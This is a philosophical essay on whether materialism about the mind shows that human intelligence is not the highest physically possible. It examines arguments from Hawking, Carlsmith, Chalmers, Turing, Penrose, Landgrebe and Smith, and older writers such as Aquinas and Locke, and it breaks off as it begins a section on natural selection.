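# Materialism and whether human intelligence is the highest physically possible

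## The argument and the terms it uses

Materialism about the mind, also called physicalism, is the view that physical facts make up or determine everything about the mind. On this view, a human brain is one of a vast number of possible arrangements of matter, and a person's intelligence comes from how that matter is structured and how it works. Many scientists and philosophers infer that there is no special reason to think humans are the most intelligent things physics allows. The inference is about what the laws of nature permit, not whether or when anyone will build something smarter than a human, although many people who use the argument are writing about artificial intelligence (AI).

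In steps, the argument runs:

1. How intelligent a thing is depends on its physical configuration, meaning the arrangement of its matter together with the way it works.
2. A human brain is one physical configuration among a vast number of possible ones.
3. Nothing in physics singles out the human brain as the most intelligent of them.
4. So there is no special reason to think that human intelligence is the highest physically possible.

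The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell stated most of this argument in one sentence of *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (2014), an article for the British newspaper *The Independent*. They wrote that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised in ways that perform" computations beyond those of "the arrangements of particles in human brains". They assumed step 1, that what a brain achieves results from how its particles are arranged.

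In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2015) observes that "mere matter" can acquire general intelligence, because the "salty porridge" in human heads has done so, and he sees no reason why a sufficiently advanced computer could not do the same. This point alone supports only the claim that computers could match human intelligence. Harris adds that ordinary computers already surpass people at memory and calculation, so a general intelligence running on one would be ahead of humans from the start unless its designers deliberately limited it.

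In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith claims that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He argues that they depend on a single organ with very specific constraints, such as cell count, energy and signalling speed, and that other possible brains or artificial systems would escape some or all of these. Carlsmith also cites the variation in ability among humans and across species, and the success of machines at particular tasks.

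A reader can follow the reasoning without sharing these writers' worries about AI. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave the talk *Superintelligence* (2016) to guard an audience against such worries, yet it lays out much the same premises. He thinks most people will easily accept that the brain is an ordinary, though extraordinarily complicated, configuration of matter.

### What the terms commit one to

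The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the slogan of physicalism as "everything is physical". Physicalists can accept that there are biological, psychological and moral things, but they hold that these are ultimately physical, or "at least bear an important relation to the physical". The usual candidate for that relation is supervenience. Mental facts supervene on physical facts if two things cannot differ mentally without differing physically. Similarly, the picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels because it cannot change unless a pixel changes. If intelligence supervenes on the physical, then two people who differ in intelligence must also differ physically, whether or not anyone can find the difference.

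Step 1 needs only supervenience, which leaves open which physical differences matter to intelligence and how large those differences could be. Because step 1 concerns only intelligence, it does not require materialism about the whole mind. David Chalmers, for example, rejects materialism about consciousness but defends the possibility of intelligence greater than human. But someone who thinks that reasoning takes place in an immaterial soul will reject step 1.

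A system's substrate is the material it consists of, such as neurons or silicon. Discussions of machines often combine a claim about substrate with the claim that the brain is physical. The text of Cegłowski's talk on the site Idle Words, for example, puts both the premise that the brain is ordinary matter and the premise that electronic components could emulate it under the heading "No Quantum Shenanigans". But the brain could be physical even if electronic components could not emulate it. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Cegłowski names as a dissenter, suspects that thought depends on quantum processes that a conventional computer could not reproduce. This is a view about which physics the brain uses, and it is consistent with the brain being physical. The four steps above do not mention silicon, and a better brain made of neurons would serve the argument as well as any computer.

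Intelligence here means the capacity to solve problems and reach goals across many settings. This is close to the definition in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021), "the capacity to realize complex goals", but adds breadth. Korteling and colleagues chose their definition to avoid defining intelligence by reference to humans, which would settle the question in advance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related but more formal background measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more.

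Carlsmith resists definitions of this kind. He uses "more intelligent" to mean only better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering and the like, and expressly not better at achieving objectives. The distinction matters because a rich person may achieve more goals than a more intelligent poor person. "Capacity" in the working definition should therefore cover cognitive abilities but not wealth or physical strength. Carlsmith concedes that intelligence in this sense has many dimensions but thinks it can still be compared, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though houses differ in many dimensions. This works when the gap is wide, but helps less when one mind is better at some things and worse at others. Cegłowski doubts that intelligence is a quantity that can have a maximum. None of these definitions includes experience, and Harris leaves open whether a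 superhuman machine would be conscious.

It also matters whether "human intelligence" means that of one person or of humanity as a whole. The research group AI Impacts (2022) counts a system as human-level if it can do virtually any task as well as the people who are best at it, and observes that no single brain meets this standard. A surgeon cannot do a jurist's work, for example, so only the population as a whole qualifies. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence, above large and well-coordinated groups of experts. A configuration could therefore exceed every individual human but fall short of humanity as a whole. The argument in its plain form compares single brains with other single configurations, and a claim about whole societies needs more support.

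### The absolute scale

Korteling and colleagues separate two ways of judging human intelligence. Compared with other animals, humans look highly intelligent, with even their nearest primate relatives far behind. But human intelligence may turn out to be very limited on an absolute scale that runs from zero to what is physically possible. Like Hawking and colleagues, they argue that no physical law prevents someone from building a system of quarks and atoms with much more computing power and intelligence than a brain. As everyday signs of human limits, they note that working memory handles perhaps 10 to 50 bits per second, that people cannot carry out two tasks at once if both need deliberate attention, and that people forget much of what they learn.

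The proposal is useful because it counters the habit of assuming that the cleverest animal on Earth must be near the upper limit of intelligence. Being the cleverest only ranks humans against other animals. But the scale has no marked upper end. One can place mice, chimpanzees and people in order, but without knowing where the top lies, one cannot tell what fraction of the scale people have covered. Everyday human limitations do not locate the top either. A calculator beats people at sums, which shows that human ability is not the limit in arithmetic, but does not show the same for intelligence in general.

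The argument also shifts from computing power to intelligence. Hawking and colleagues write of "more advanced computations", while Korteling and colleagues mention "computing power and intelligence" together. It is easy to grant that matter can compute more than a brain does. The argument further assumes, plausibly, that the extra computation would yield extra intelligence.

### Four things "the highest" can mean

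Someone who rejects the conclusion holds that human intelligence is the highest possible. This might mean that humans are the global maximum, so no physically possible configuration of matter is more intelligent. That is an extremely strong claim, because a single smarter possible configuration would refute it, even if it never came to exist.

A much weaker claim is that humans are a local maximum, so that no small change would make them more intelligent, though something very different might be. Cegłowski's comparison of a cheetah with a motorcycle shows how this claim could be true and the stronger one false. Before machines, a person who saw a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle does, but no series of small improvements to a cheetah produces one, and evolution led to motorcycles only by first producing animals that build things. A cheetah could therefore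 be as fast as a running cat can get and still be slower than a motorcycle. The ordinary variation among people that Carlsmith mentions already shows that a typical brain is not a local maximum, since very similar brains do better. The claim could be true only of the best human brains, or of the general design. In one version, which Cegłowski offers half in jest, human-level intelligence could be a trade-off, and any mind much beyond it might be crippled by despair.

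Humans might also be close to the maximum without being at it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts that machines could match human intelligence but denies that they could far exceed it treats human intelligence as roughly the upper bound for machines. Such a sceptic seems committed to the claim that humans are near the maximum. Nobody has measured how near they are. Cegłowski remarks that the smartest possible mind may be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that which of these is true is "an empirical question that we don't know how to answer". The claim that humans are near the maximum is also stronger than the claim that a maximum exists. Kevin Kelly, on the site The Technium, finds no evidence for the assumption that intelligence can expand without limit. He may well be right, but the limit may still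 be far above human intelligence.

Finally, human intelligence might be the highest that anyone could produce in practice. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) mentions in passing that AI capability may run into either a conceptual limit or a practical one. AI Impacts illustrates the difference between what is possible and what is practical with Niagara Falls. The exact course of the water over the falls during the last ten minutes is physically possible, because it has just happened, but perhaps no one will ever be able to make it happen again on purpose. AI Impacts does not expect intelligence to be like this, because the obstacles in the Niagara case, such as the lack of a usable description of the target, do not seem to apply.

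Claims about what intelligence could physically exist are easily confused with claims about what people could build. Tegmark told the *Guardian*, in a remark that MIT News reproduces, that no law of physics says "we can't build machines more intelligent than us". This is a claim about building, which requires more than the physical possibility of such machines. The opposite mistake is to treat a limit on machines as a limit on all intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the thesis that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and dismisses the reply that brains are physical, that physical systems are computable, and that a computer could therefore do whatever a brain does. The thesis is hard to square with recent machine achievements; Genewein and colleagues list, among other things, a proof of blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid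 flow. Even if the thesis were true, it would limit only machines, and a differently organised brain could still be smarter than any human one.

If humans are the global maximum, then they are also a local maximum, close to the top, and the best that anyone could produce. None of these weaker claims implies the global one. An argument that refutes the global claim may not refute the weaker ones, and evidence for a weaker claim gives little support to the global claim.

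### How strong a conclusion

Those who deny that humans are the highest also differ in how much they assert, sometimes within a single paragraph.

No known law of physics mentions brains or sets a cap at their level, which anyone can check. The boldest position goes further and holds that materialism proves human intelligence is not the highest physically possible. The sentence from Hawking and colleagues can be read this way, especially because it comes straight after the assertion that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". But a thing is physically possible if the laws of physics do not rule it out, so saying that no law rules out an arrangement more capable than the brain just means that such an arrangement is possible. That is the conclusion, at least for computation, so it cannot also be the evidence.

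An ordinary configuration of matter can be at the top of a physical scale without any law of physics referring to it. Nickel-62, for example, has the most tightly bound nucleus for its number of particles, but no law refers to nickel. This fact follows from the forces between protons and neutrons, which are the same forces as in every other nucleus. Human brains are presumably not at the top of the scale of intelligence, but neither step 3 nor materialism shows this.

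Step 4 supports only the more cautious claim that materialism gives no reason to think humans are the maximum. How much this claim matters depends on how hard people have looked for a reason. Someone who has never counted the coins in a jar, for example, has no reason to think the number is even or odd. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports an unsuccessful search for principled arguments that AI must stop improving once it matches the best humans, and describes this evidence as "somewhat anecdotal". The unsuccessful search shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter.

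The third position is that materialism together with other facts makes a human maximum improbable. Harris (2016) takes it in *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, saying that people do not stand "on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it, likely". Carlsmith also takes this position, as do Genewein and colleagues, who think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together. The improbability depends on the other facts, and the number of possible configurations is not enough to establish it. If brains were drawn at random from many configurations, any given one would be unlikely to be the most intelligent, but brains are the product of natural selection, which may have favoured intelligence.

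AI Impacts makes a more careful argument. It says that there is no known reason to think brains are near the limit and that artificial minds have some advantages, and concludes that systems substantially better than humans are very likely possible. It acknowledges that people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly and that there is little room to improve at choosing lunch from a menu. It thinks there is plenty of room to improve at most other tasks, but says it has seen no careful accounting of how much. Such an accounting would have to cover how the brain evolved, what neurons cannot do, how far the brain is from the limits of physics, and whether "more intelligent" still has a definite meaning so far above the human level.

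## What materialism about the mind entails, and what has to be added

Estimating how much room there is above the human level of intelligence would require drawing on several sciences. Materialism alone cannot settle the question, and a small model shows why.

### A world with three configurations

In a hypothetical world, the laws of nature allow exactly three brains, with intelligence scores of 0, 1 and 2. The human brain scores 2. Everything in this world is physical, and brains with different scores differ physically, so materialism is true. The human brain is also the most intelligent configuration possible there.

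Another imagined world is the same except that its laws allow a fourth configuration, which scores 3. This world is also wholly physical, because the fourth configuration is just another arrangement of matter, but the human brain no longer has the highest score.

A claim follows from a premise only if it is true in every possible case where the premise is true. Materialism is true in both the world with three configurations and the world with four, but humans are the maximum only in the world with three. Materialism therefore entails neither that humans are the maximum nor that they are not.

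Let C be the set of configurations that physics allows, h the most intelligent human brain, and s(c) the intelligence of a configuration c. If intelligence supervenes on the physical, then s is a function, because two physically identical configurations cannot have different scores. Humans are the global maximum if s(h) ≥ s(c) for every c in C. Supervenience is consistent both with functions that peak at h and with functions that do not. The size of C does not settle the question either, because adding a billion configurations with a score of 1 to the smaller world would still leave the human brain with the highest score in it.

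If intelligence supervenes on the physical, then the actual laws, together with a definition of intelligence, fix which configurations are possible and how intelligent each one is. The question therefore has an answer in physics, and a critic might object that comparing worlds with different laws proves little. But the answer depends on the details of the laws. Someone who knew that minds are physical but knew nothing about neurons or the energy that computing takes could not work out which of the two imaginary worlds was more like the actual one.

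### What materialism contributes

Materialism still matters to the argument because it rules out one thing that could keep every other arrangement of matter below the human level. Suppose that thinking requires a soul and that only humans have souls. An engineer or a breeder could then add neurons, shorten the connections between them or replace them with something faster, but would never produce a thinker, because changing the matter would not add a soul. Humans would be the most intelligent embodied creatures possible, even if their brains were badly designed.

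Materialists deny that the mind has any non-physical ingredient, so on this view nothing non-physical stops other arrangements of matter from having the features that make a human brain intelligent, or better ones.

Harris points out that matter has already reached the human level. In the model, this guarantees that some configuration scores 2, but not that one scores 3.

### Higher minds without materialism

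Many people who believed in souls ranked human minds below other minds, which suggests that belief in souls is not what put humans at the top. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, wrote in *Question 79. The intellectual powers*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, that the human intellect is "the lowest in the order of intelligence". He ranked minds by how much of their possible knowledge they actually have at any moment. In his view, God's intellect already contains everything, an angel always understands whatever it naturally can, and a human being starts out like a blank tablet and has to learn.

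Aquinas even took the way people think as evidence of a higher intellect. People understand only some things, and they reach the truth by reasoning. He held that whatever has a quality imperfectly depends on something that has it fully, so the human soul must get its power to understand from a higher intellect. In *Whether an angel's knowledge is discursive*, another article of the *Summa*, he attributed step-by-step reasoning to the "feebleness" of the light in human intellects. Angels, he thought, see the consequences of a principle at once in the principle itself, so an angel would see a theorem in the axioms without having to prove it.

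Aquinas also ranked the angels. According to *Whether the higher angels understand by more universal species*, a higher angel understands everything through fewer and more general ideas than a lower one. Aquinas compared this with human differences in understanding. Some people cannot grasp a truth until someone explains every detail, while others grasp a great deal from very little. Carlsmith appeals to the same variation among people.

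Angels have no bodies, so even if they exist, they are not physical things more intelligent than humans. Aquinas thought that "among these lower things nothing is more perfect than the human soul", meaning the creatures of the natural world. He could therefore rank humans lowest among intellects and highest among earthly creatures. Someone who believes in souls can accept or reject the claim that human intelligence is the maximum for embodied creatures, and so can a materialist.

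John Locke reached a similar ranking from observation and theology. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he noted that the visible world has no gaps below humans. Some fish have wings, some birds live in the water, and seals live both on land and at sea. Since the creatures below humans differ by small steps, he thought it fitting that those above should also rise by small steps towards an infinite God. He reasoned that humans are much further from God than from the lowest kind of being, so there are probably "far more species of creatures above us than there are beneath".

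Locke's reasoning looks a little like the modern argument, because he starts from the human place on a scale and infers that there is a good deal above it. But he relies on God to justify that inference. Without God as a premise, a continuous series of animals below humans gives no reason to expect anything above them. In the model, the scores 0, 1 and 2 rise in even steps, but the series may stop at 2.

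Elsewhere in the *Essay*, Locke suggested that other creatures of his own shape might have "more and better" faculties than he had, and that others might have reason in a body very different from the human one. Because they have bodies, these creatures are closer than his spirits to the physical possibilities at issue. He said only that they may exist, to show that no particular faculty is essential to an individual, and gave no evidence that they do.

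Alexander Pope used the ranking to mock human pride. In *Epistle II* of *An Essay on Man* (1733–34), superior beings watch Isaac Newton work out the laws of nature. They admire such wisdom in an earthly creature and, in the spelling given by Today in Science History, "shew'd a NEWTON as we shew an Ape". The greatest human mind is to them what a clever animal is to people. The first epistle describes a "vast chain of being" that runs from God through angels and humans down to insects. Pope took this ranking for granted, and his lines are no evidence for it. But they do show that, long before anyone argued about computers, people could find it natural that the best human mind should be far from the best mind.

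### Turing on souls and wishful thinking

Belief in souls can support the claim that human intelligence is the highest physically possible if one adds that only humans receive souls. Alan Turing discussed this version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), his paper on whether machines can think. According to the theological objection, as Turing stated it, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given a soul to every human being but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think.

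Turing accepted none of this but tried to answer in theological terms. He found it arbitrary to class animals with machines, since he thought living things differ more from lifeless ones than humans do from other animals. He also thought the objection seriously restricted God's omnipotence. God should be free to give an elephant a soul, though one might expect him to do so only if a mutation also gave the elephant a suitably improved brain. The same could hold for a machine, and its builders would then be providing a home for a soul, much as parents do. Turing then dismissed his own reply as speculation. Theological arguments generally did not impress him, and he recalled that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible to prove that the Earth stands still.

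The elephant example is useful because it shows that the soul is a barrier only if God, or whatever else assigns souls, refuses them to every arrangement of matter except the human one. If a better brain would receive a soul, then intelligence still depends on how matter is arranged, and nothing prevents an animal with a soul from being more intelligent than people. The example does not refute the belief in souls, and a thinking elephant of this kind would still owe its intelligence partly to something non-physical. *God, souls, and Turing*, a later paper defending the theological objection, argues that the objection is stronger than Turing and most readers since have assumed.

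Another objection, which Turing called "heads in the sand", is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so one should hope and believe that they cannot. He wrote that people seldom say this openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. He thought people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably "necessarily superior", because then they cannot lose their position. He suspected that this feeling is strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking most. He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

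Turing was right that hope is not evidence. But people can believe a true thing for a bad reason, so his diagnosis of wishful thinking is not evidence against the view that human intelligence is the highest possible. It is useful as a warning to check whether a proposed limit at the human level has any support besides being comforting.

### From equal to better

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated the claim that something could match human intelligence from the claim that something could exceed it. This distinction shows where materialism stops helping. He wrote about what people will be able to build, using "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

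His main reason to expect AI is the emulation argument. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Without its timescales, the argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI, unless something keeps people from using the capacity.

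Chalmers defined a machine as a complex system whose parts and their interactions follow laws. Other organs appear to be machines in this sense, and he saw no reason to treat the brain as an exception. He supported step 2 by arguing that one can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and can therefore emulate any machine by simulating its microphysics.

The first step relies on something like materialism and establishes only equality with human intelligence. A perfect emulation of a human brain scores 2. Chalmers observed that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains better does not yield more intelligent systems. Faster hardware does not help by his measure, because he treated speed and intelligence as independent. But if intelligence is the capacity to solve problems and reach goals, speed plausibly counts, because many problems have deadlines and every human thinker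 has a limited lifetime. A much faster copy of a human brain would then be more intelligent than the original, if physics allows one.

To get from human-level AI to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, Chalmers added the extension premise that if there is AI, there will be AI+. He supported it with the idea of an extendible method, a method of producing intelligence that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as he pointed out, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. He considered programming, machine learning and artificial evolution much more promising, because people routinely improve programs and learning algorithms after first getting them to work.

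By definition, an extendible method can produce something more intelligent, so the claim that a method is extendible already assumes that something more intelligent is possible. Chalmers said that the premises about extending the method follow immediately from the definition, and that the only question is whether an extendible method will produce AI at all.

He then described an opponent who denies it because "we lie at a limit point in intelligence space", or may do, so that humans are as intelligent as any system could be. Such an opponent can accept the whole emulation argument, including its premise that the brain is a machine, and can expect human-level machines as confidently as Chalmers did. In effect, the opponent thinks the actual world is like the model with three configurations, with the human score at the top. Chalmers did not claim to refute this view, but he found it implausible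 in advance. He later added that the laws of physics may limit intelligence but that there is little reason to think human cognition is close to the limit. He also thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound. That is a claim about biology and needs its own examination.

Chalmers also mentioned two weaker views, that humans are only a local maximum and that people's ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly the human level. Either would block his prediction, because it requires people or their machines to reach AI+, but neither would make humans the global maximum.

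### The premises that have to be added

The physical argument needs more than materialism but less than the extension premise. Adding the premise that some possible configuration is more intelligent than every human would assume the conclusion. A useful premise must be one that can be checked without already knowing the answer.

One way to argue from materialism that human intelligence is not the highest physically possible is to add two claims about a physical feature, such as the number of cells in a brain or the speed of its signals. The first is that more of this feature would still increase intelligence at the human level if everything else stayed the same. The second is that physics allows a configuration with more of the feature than any human brain and no worse in other respects. If both claims are true of even one feature, greater intelligence than ours is physically possible. Carlsmith's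 list of the brain's constraints can supply candidate features.

Both additions can fail. More cells might not help beyond some number, or might help only if the signals between them also became faster. Increasing a feature might be easy in isolation but always make something else worse. An opponent who believes in a limit point has to say that every feature, and every combination of features, meets some obstacle of this sort. That is a large claim about physics and biology, but materialism does not exclude it.

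In this version of the argument, materialism ensures that "everything else" covers only physical things. If intelligence also depended on a soul, one could increase the number of cells, hold every other physical factor constant, and still not know how intelligence would change, because the soul might have a fixed power of its own.

### Why Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block accepted that people might be able to emulate a brain but denied that the emulation would thereby have a mind or be intelligent. Chalmers distinguishes these objections from doubts about whether an emulation is possible. He says they rely on the idea that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack inner aspects of mentality, such as consciousness, understanding, or intentionality (the property thoughts have of being about something).

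Chalmers thinks these objections fail because a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would, in his view, share the important inner aspects too. But to avoid relying on that claim, he stipulated that intelligence is measured entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. The conclusion remains interesting because systems that produced apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent.

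This is a choice about what to discuss, and it does not show that Searle was wrong about understanding. It suits the question of the highest possible intelligence reasonably well, because solving problems and reaching goals are things that a system does. Someone who insists that intelligence includes conscious understanding would not count an unconscious machine as intelligent, however well it performed, but would still have no reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible. Searle was not a dualist and regarded minds as biological products of brains, and a larger or better-organised living brain could presumably have conscious understanding too.

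Behavioural measurement also leaves unanswered an objection that Chalmers considered perhaps the most important. The brain might not be a mechanical system, because non-physical processes might affect what it does and therefore how people behave. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for this stronger form. He added that even if consciousness affects behaviour, there is little reason to think nothing else could play its role, but he did not regard the matter as entirely settled.

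### Materialists who tie the mind to neurons

A materialist can hold that minds require a particular material. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the mind–brain identity theory of the 1950s, which J. J. C. Smart defended in 1959. On this theory, sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H2O. Anything that is not H2O is not water, so if intelligence were a type of brain process in the same sense, a computer could not have it.

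Hilary Putnam's 1967 reply introduced multiple realizability, the thesis that systems made of different materials can share the same mental capacity or state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If pain were one type of physical and chemical state, all these animals would have to share it, and nothing that cannot feel pain could have it. But their nervous systems differ greatly, and evolution often produces similar functions in different ways. The identity theory was also meant to hold as a law of nature, so it had to cover possible creatures as well as actual ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the examples of a Martian and a robot, whose physical state when in pain might differ from a human's.

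Many philosophers then moved to functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by bodily damage and leads to distress, a wish for relief and attempts to protect the injured part. Similarly, a device counts as a mousetrap because of what it does to mice, whether it is made of wood, wire or plastic.

In reply, the identity theorist David Lewis suggested that identities between mental and physical states are relative to a kind of nervous system, so pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. He compared this with a lottery whose one winning number can be 03 one week and 61 the next. Later writers added the example of temperature, which is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a solid or a plasma. Physicists do not conclude from this that temperature is mysterious.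 Other critics questioned whether mental states have such varied physical bases. John Bickle, for instance, pointed out that neuroscientists who experiment on animals routinely assume that the mechanisms are much the same across species.

This dispute matters little to whether human intelligence is the highest physically possible. Multiple realizability is the thesis that different materials can support the same capacity. In the model, this means that several configurations score 2 instead of one. The thesis widens the range of things that can think as well as humans do, and we can hope that some of them could be improved in ways neurons cannot, but it does not guarantee that any configuration scores 3.

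Rejecting it does not show that human intelligence is the highest possible either. On the strictest view, only neurons can think, so computers have no intelligence, however impressive their outputs. But neurons can be arranged in a great many ways, and the human arrangement would still have to be the best of them. To rule out the others as well, one would have to identify intelligence with exactly what happens in a human brain. Humans would then be the maximum by definition, which Korteling and colleagues set out to avoid. It would also be odd to define intelligence this way, since the word refers to the ability to solve problems, which is already a matter of what a thing does. Someone could accept the identity theory for pain and still be a functionalist about intelligence.

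### Penrose and the limits of algorithms

Some materialists doubt that computation of any kind could reproduce human thought. The best-known argument starts from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of logic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that humans are therefore more sophisticated than any machine. Like Lucas, Penrose holds that the brain is not an ordinary algorithmic system.

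Turing had already considered this "mathematical objection", using his own result about digital computers. If a computer is given a description of a suitably related machine and asked whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to any question, then for some such machines it will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who finds a question one machine fails has not beaten all machines at once. He wrote that people might be cleverer than any given machine, but "there might be other machines cleverer again, and so on".

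Even if Penrose is right, it does not follow that human intelligence is the highest physically possible. As Chalmers points out, an artificial system might exploit the same quantum processes that Penrose thinks the brain uses. So might an animal with a different brain. If unusual physics gives the brain an advantage, that physics is available in nature, and it would be a further claim that humans already make the best possible use of it.

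Chalmers developed the point in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his article of the same name. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord had objected that a system at the level of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can never create one whose powers exceed that level. Chalmers answered that intelligence does not depend only on computational class. If humans are at the Turing level, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and they differ enormously in intelligence. If humans are above that level, nature contains non-computational processes that other systems could also use.

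The example of Einstein shows that minds in the same computational class can be very unequal in intelligence, so a mind can be in the top class without being at the top of the scale. It does not show that greater intelligence than Einstein's is possible. Chalmers makes only the cautious form of the argument, that Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the upper end.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

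Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith are strict materialists, but they argue that machines cannot match human intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they call their position "nomological monism", describe it as a version of strict materialism, and say they have never suggested that intelligence involves anything non-physical. Their objection concerns what mathematics can describe.

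Landgrebe and Smith contrast systems whose behaviour explicit equations can capture with what they call complex systems, which exchange energy with their surroundings and never settle into equilibrium. Complex systems change over time in ways that depend on context, and they have no stable set of possible states. The human organism in its natural and social environment is, in their view, such a system. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing will reproduce its behaviour.

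They make the argument more precise using ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one instance for long enough gives the same average as looking at many instances at once. For a quantity X that changes with time t, the average of X(t) over a single history approaches the expected value E[X] as the history gets longer. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ, and observations can depend on where the process started and what has happened to it since.

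Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds, a single player gets about as many good rounds as bad ones, so the long-run factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, a few very lucky players raise average wealth to about 130 times the starting amount, while a typical player has about half a percent of the starting amount left.

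A machine learning system adjusts itself to minimise its average error on a sample of past data. That average is a good guide to future error only if future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so new cases never come from quite the same distribution, and good performance in training guarantees nothing about later performance.

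The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so non-ergodicity cannot be the whole difficulty. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is a simple example that does not carry over to real complex systems, so their argument depends mainly on complexity. The lack of a guarantee also does not make success impossible, since people often manage in new situations with no guarantee that their past experience will serve them.

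The theoretical reply that Landgrebe and Smith take most seriously comes from the physicist David Deutsch. The original Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can compute anything that an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about physics, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Classical computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer. A brain is presumably a finitely realizable physical system, so the principle implies that a quantum computer could simulate one.

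Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. First, the principle is a conjecture, and they argue that modern physics does not support it. Second, they argue that it applies only if someone already has the system's initial state and its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system changes. For a brain, that would mean describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment with which they constantly exchange energy and information. Nobody has such a description or could make the measurements it requires. Third, they argue that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

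The reply about the Hamiltonian is strong against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but weaker against Chalmers, whose emulation has to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour. When the commentator Arkady Plotnitsky raised a similar worry about complexity, Chalmers answered that he saw little reason to think the processes relevant to intelligence were too complex to emulate within a few centuries, though he admitted that his estimates were not science. A machine also does not need a model of a human being to solve the problems that humans solve. For example, the machine-made mathematical proofs of 2026 were produced without simulating mathematicians.

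The reply about a single history seems merely to restate what brains are like. A living person is also one history of a non-ergodic system and has no predictive model of the whole environment, but is still intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. So by their own account, at least one kind of physical system can do what they say no algorithm can.

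Their reasoning also shows why the thesis limits only machines. They claim that nobody can obtain models of the dynamics of complex systems, not that those dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. Evolution produced the human brain without such a model. Chalmers mentions genetic, pharmacological and surgical ways of enhancing a brain, and some of the results would be wholly biological and so fall outside the argument. So would a device that used complex physical processes directly, without running an algorithm.

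Critics who think Chalmers left out something essential to human intelligence are in a similar position. In their commentaries, Susan Greenfield emphasised understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment and Chris Nunn culture. They may be right that the configuration to compare is a brain in a body in a society, rather than a brain alone. But bodies and societies are physical too, and other creatures could have them.

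Landgrebe and Smith's case would support a human maximum only with the added premise that no possible organism could cope with new situations better than people do. They don't argue for this premise, and it is hard to see what in their account could support it, since they hold that all organisms are complex systems. A biologist could accept everything they say about algorithms and still suspect that a primate with a somewhat different brain would outthink people. Whether such a primate would do so depends on how well natural selection has already optimized the human brain.

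## Why natural selection need not have maximized intelligence

The best reason to suspect that human intelligence is the highest physically possible comes from evolution. Brains in the human lineage tripled in size over the last four million years (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles 2025, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*), so natural selection was evidently able to enlarge them. If more intelligence was possible and would have helped people survive, one might expect selection to have produced it, so its absence may mean that no more was possible.

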